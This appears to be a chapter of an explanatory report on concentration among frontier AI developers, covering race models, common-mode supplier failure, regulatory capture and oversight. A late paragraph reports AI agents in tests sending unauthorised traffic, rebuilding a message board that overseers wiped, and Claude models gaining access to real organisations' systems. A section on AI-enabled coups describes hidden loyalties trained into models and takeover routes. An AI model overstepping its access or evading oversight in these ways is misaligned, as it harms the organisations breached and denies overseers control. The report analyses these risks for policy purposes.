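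Shared investors may reduce enmity in the model's sense. Microsoft and NVIDIA have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they lose less when one beats the other. But the shares that Amazon and Google held in Anthropic by early 2025 had no voting rights, and a developer's managers may care about winning even if its investors don't.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model in which the effect is measured in months. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning the market but increases the danger to everyone.

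A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. Gan's formula for the required monthly reduction is:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the cost of waiting a month, which Gan sets at 0.25%. *κ* (0.075) measures how much arriving a month earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three labs and *π* = 0.5, the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, speed would no longer help any of them win, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify waiting.

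| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk. The differences between the rows are more informative. Removing one of three labs lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, but a common rule lowers it by 69 points and leaves all three labs in business. Governments that want a slower race should therefore look for an enforceable rule before they encourage mergers.

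Gan also finds that labs would slow down just as much if each immediately published its capability findings, because none could then get ahead. This is nearly the opposite of a restricted release. It would be a poor way to release a model that writes exploits, though, because criminals could read the published findings. Gan's analysis leaves out that risk and covers only loss of control over AI.

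Having only a few developers may not prevent a dangerous race, since even two competitors can end up in one if either thinks it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a two-player race. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if that player won or tied. Players turned to unsafe choices when they fell behind.

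Mergers between American developers would also fail to end the race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would leave less time to make AI safe, draw money away from safety research and encourage secrecy. In the worst case, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they thought falling behind a rival would be even worse.

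### When everyone relies on the same supplier

Common-mode failure means many systems fail together because they share a component or supplier. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different supplier, and each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten hospitals fail in the same week is practically zero. If all ten use one supplier with the same 1% risk, the chance is 1%. The average number of hospital failures is the same in both cases, but when all ten fail together, no neighbouring hospital can take their ambulances.

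A failure of this kind happened on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, the security company that later became a Glasswing partner, sent its customers an update with a new rule for detecting attacks. The rule checked a 21st input, but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines couldn't restart properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

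Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That was enough to ground flights, postpone operations and take broadcasters off air, because CrowdStrike's customers included so many large organisations. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. A market-share index wouldn't have predicted this damage because it measures how much each supplier sells, while the damage depended on what customers were doing with the product.

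Akimitsu cites research on natural disasters that found something similar in ordinary supply chains. When a disaster hits a supplier, its customers lose most if they buy a specialised product they can't easily get elsewhere. Mythos was such a product for many security teams in June, when the US government's order led Anthropic to switch it off for everyone.

AI security tools can also fail together without anyone noticing. Suppose two companies check the same open-source program and each misses 10% of its serious flaws. If they use models with unrelated weaknesses, only about 1% of the flaws get past both checks. If they use the same model and it overlooks the same flaws each time, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. The Glasswing partners mostly searched different software, but they depended on one model's strengths and weaknesses. Partners that later joined OpenAI's programme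 as well are better protected against this kind of failure.

Concentration can make failures less frequent, because a large supplier may have more engineers and test its updates better than the small ones it replaces. If it fails a tenth as often as each of ten small suppliers, its customers suffer a tenth as many failures overall. Whether they are better off depends on how much more harm results when they all fail at once, and for hospitals or payment systems it can be a great deal more. Sending CrowdStrike's update to a few machines first could have limited the damage, and would have cost customers far less than finding a second supplier.

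### Political influence and missing checks

The economist Luigi Zingales has argued that a company with a strong market position has both the money and a reason to influence politicians. That influence can help the company keep its position. When a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, economists call it regulatory capture.

AI developers have unusual opportunities to influence their regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments depend on the laboratories they regulate for government operations, and sometimes for investment and tax revenue. Officials also need the companies' expertise. The White House asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to comment on its testing framework but generally kept smaller developers out of the previews. The three companies may have given good advice, but nobody with different interests was in a comparable position to object.

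Companies can capture their regulators, but the government can also gain dangerous influence over companies. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its best product in June, which a captured regulator would have been unlikely to do. A government that can do that to one company in an afternoon can put strong pressure on all of them. The AI Now Institute complained in 2025 that technology companies were already giving in to the administration's political demands.

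Concentration also leaves fewer companies to find one another's mistakes. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards even though Amazon had invested billions of dollars in the company, which shows that an investor can still be a useful critic. But Amazon also has its own models and a large staff of experts. A smaller customer whose product depends on Anthropic might hesitate to complain to the government.

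### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

The most serious worry about concentration is about AI that works as intended. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country, even an established democracy. Someone who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers, police officers and officials, and many of them may refuse. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a coup would no longer require their cooperation.

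They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside a developer could train hidden loyalties into a model, which would work normally for every customer until it acted on them. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan a takeover, build weapons or break into the systems its opponents rely on.

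The third route is directly relevant to restricted release, because the developer's own staff have a model to themselves before any partner gets it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government can then have access for up to 30 days before the partners do. Neither period looks long enough for a coup with a model like Mythos, which is very good at breaking into computers but can't command an army. The danger would be greater with a much more capable model, especially if AI speeds up AI research so much that a few months' head start becomes a very large lead in capability.

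Davidson and colleagues want developers to check their models for hidden loyalties and to have clear rules against using AI for a coup. They also think several independent groups should have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no one group has them alone. By that standard, 200 partners are better than one. But most of those partners use the model on Anthropic's terms and through accounts it can close. If Anthropic's leadership were the threat, the partners would lose access when they needed it most.

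This argument is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and researchers have no AI-enabled coup to study. It still affects how to interpret the race models, because merging all developers into one would stop them from racing but would also create the single project that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### What happened in 2026

Having only a few leading developers didn't slow the race. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the laboratories' leaders also said that none of them could slow down alone. Both race models would predict this for a small group of rivals without an enforceable rule.

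On 29 September six companies signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chip designer NVIDIA. The small number of companies may well have made it easier to sign. Gan explains that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Audits could still make each model safer, but in Gan's calculations, labs respond to extra safety work partly by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit.

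Oversight remained difficult too. In the Hugging Face break-in described earlier, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

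Both companies' own staff found the problem, and the public learned of it because the companies disclosed it. A government inspector would have had only a few companies to visit but would still have needed access to their internal records, so what companies are required to show matters more than how many there are.

Open-weight models limit what controls on the top developers can achieve. The best Chinese models trail American ones by only months on cyber tasks, and some are free to download. A rule that only the leading American companies follow can therefore delay a dangerous capability by months. Controls on chips may last longer, because a downloaded model still needs hardware to run, but they don't affect chips that people already have.

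Governments have used concentration in the supply chain to restrict access, and not always for safety. The same controls that could stop a dangerous training run can also cut a foreign hospital off from a security tool. China's gallium ban and the American suspension of Mythos differed in most ways, but each government could act quickly because there was one obvious place to apply pressure. Customers in third countries had no say in either decision.

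A chokepoint in chips, cloud or models is most useful for safety when nobody can get around it, but that is also when it does the most harm if a government misuses it or a supplier fails. This conflict can't be removed entirely, but a published rule, a time limit on emergency orders and a right of appeal would make misuse harder without weakening the chokepoint against a dangerous developer.

### Ownership, access and oversight

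People who argue about "concentration" in AI often mean different things. They may mean ownership of the models, chips and data centres, access to them, or oversight, which is the power to inspect them and stop a release. Each can become more or less concentrated while the other two stay the same.

| Change | Ownership | Access | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers merge | More concentrated | No necessary change | Fewer companies to inspect, but fewer rivals checking one another |
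| Anthropic adds 150 organisations to Glasswing | No change | Wider | Little change |
| The UK institute tests a model before release | No change | Little change | Wider |
| A developer publishes its model's weights | No change in chips or cloud | Much wider | Anyone can study the model, but nobody can monitor all its users |
| The US government approves the partners | No change | Wider or narrower, depending on its choices | One more authority, possibly the only one with a veto |
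| Anthropic lists on the stock market | More dispersed | No change | Investors learn more about its finances |

Market concentration and unequal access need different remedies. Breaking up a cloud company would spread ownership, but a rural hospital would still need someone to run a security scan. Adding that hospital to an access programme would help it but would not reduce the risk of a shared supplier failing. An open-weight model can give millions of people access even if almost all of them run it on chips from one company.

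Oversight is probably the easiest of the three to spread, because doing so doesn't require breaking up a company or giving more people a model that writes exploits. Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Those evaluators could see problems like the ones in OpenAI's tests much earlier. But evaluators can usually only ask questions, warn the company or publish what they find, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, so the company they are inspecting still decides whether to stop.
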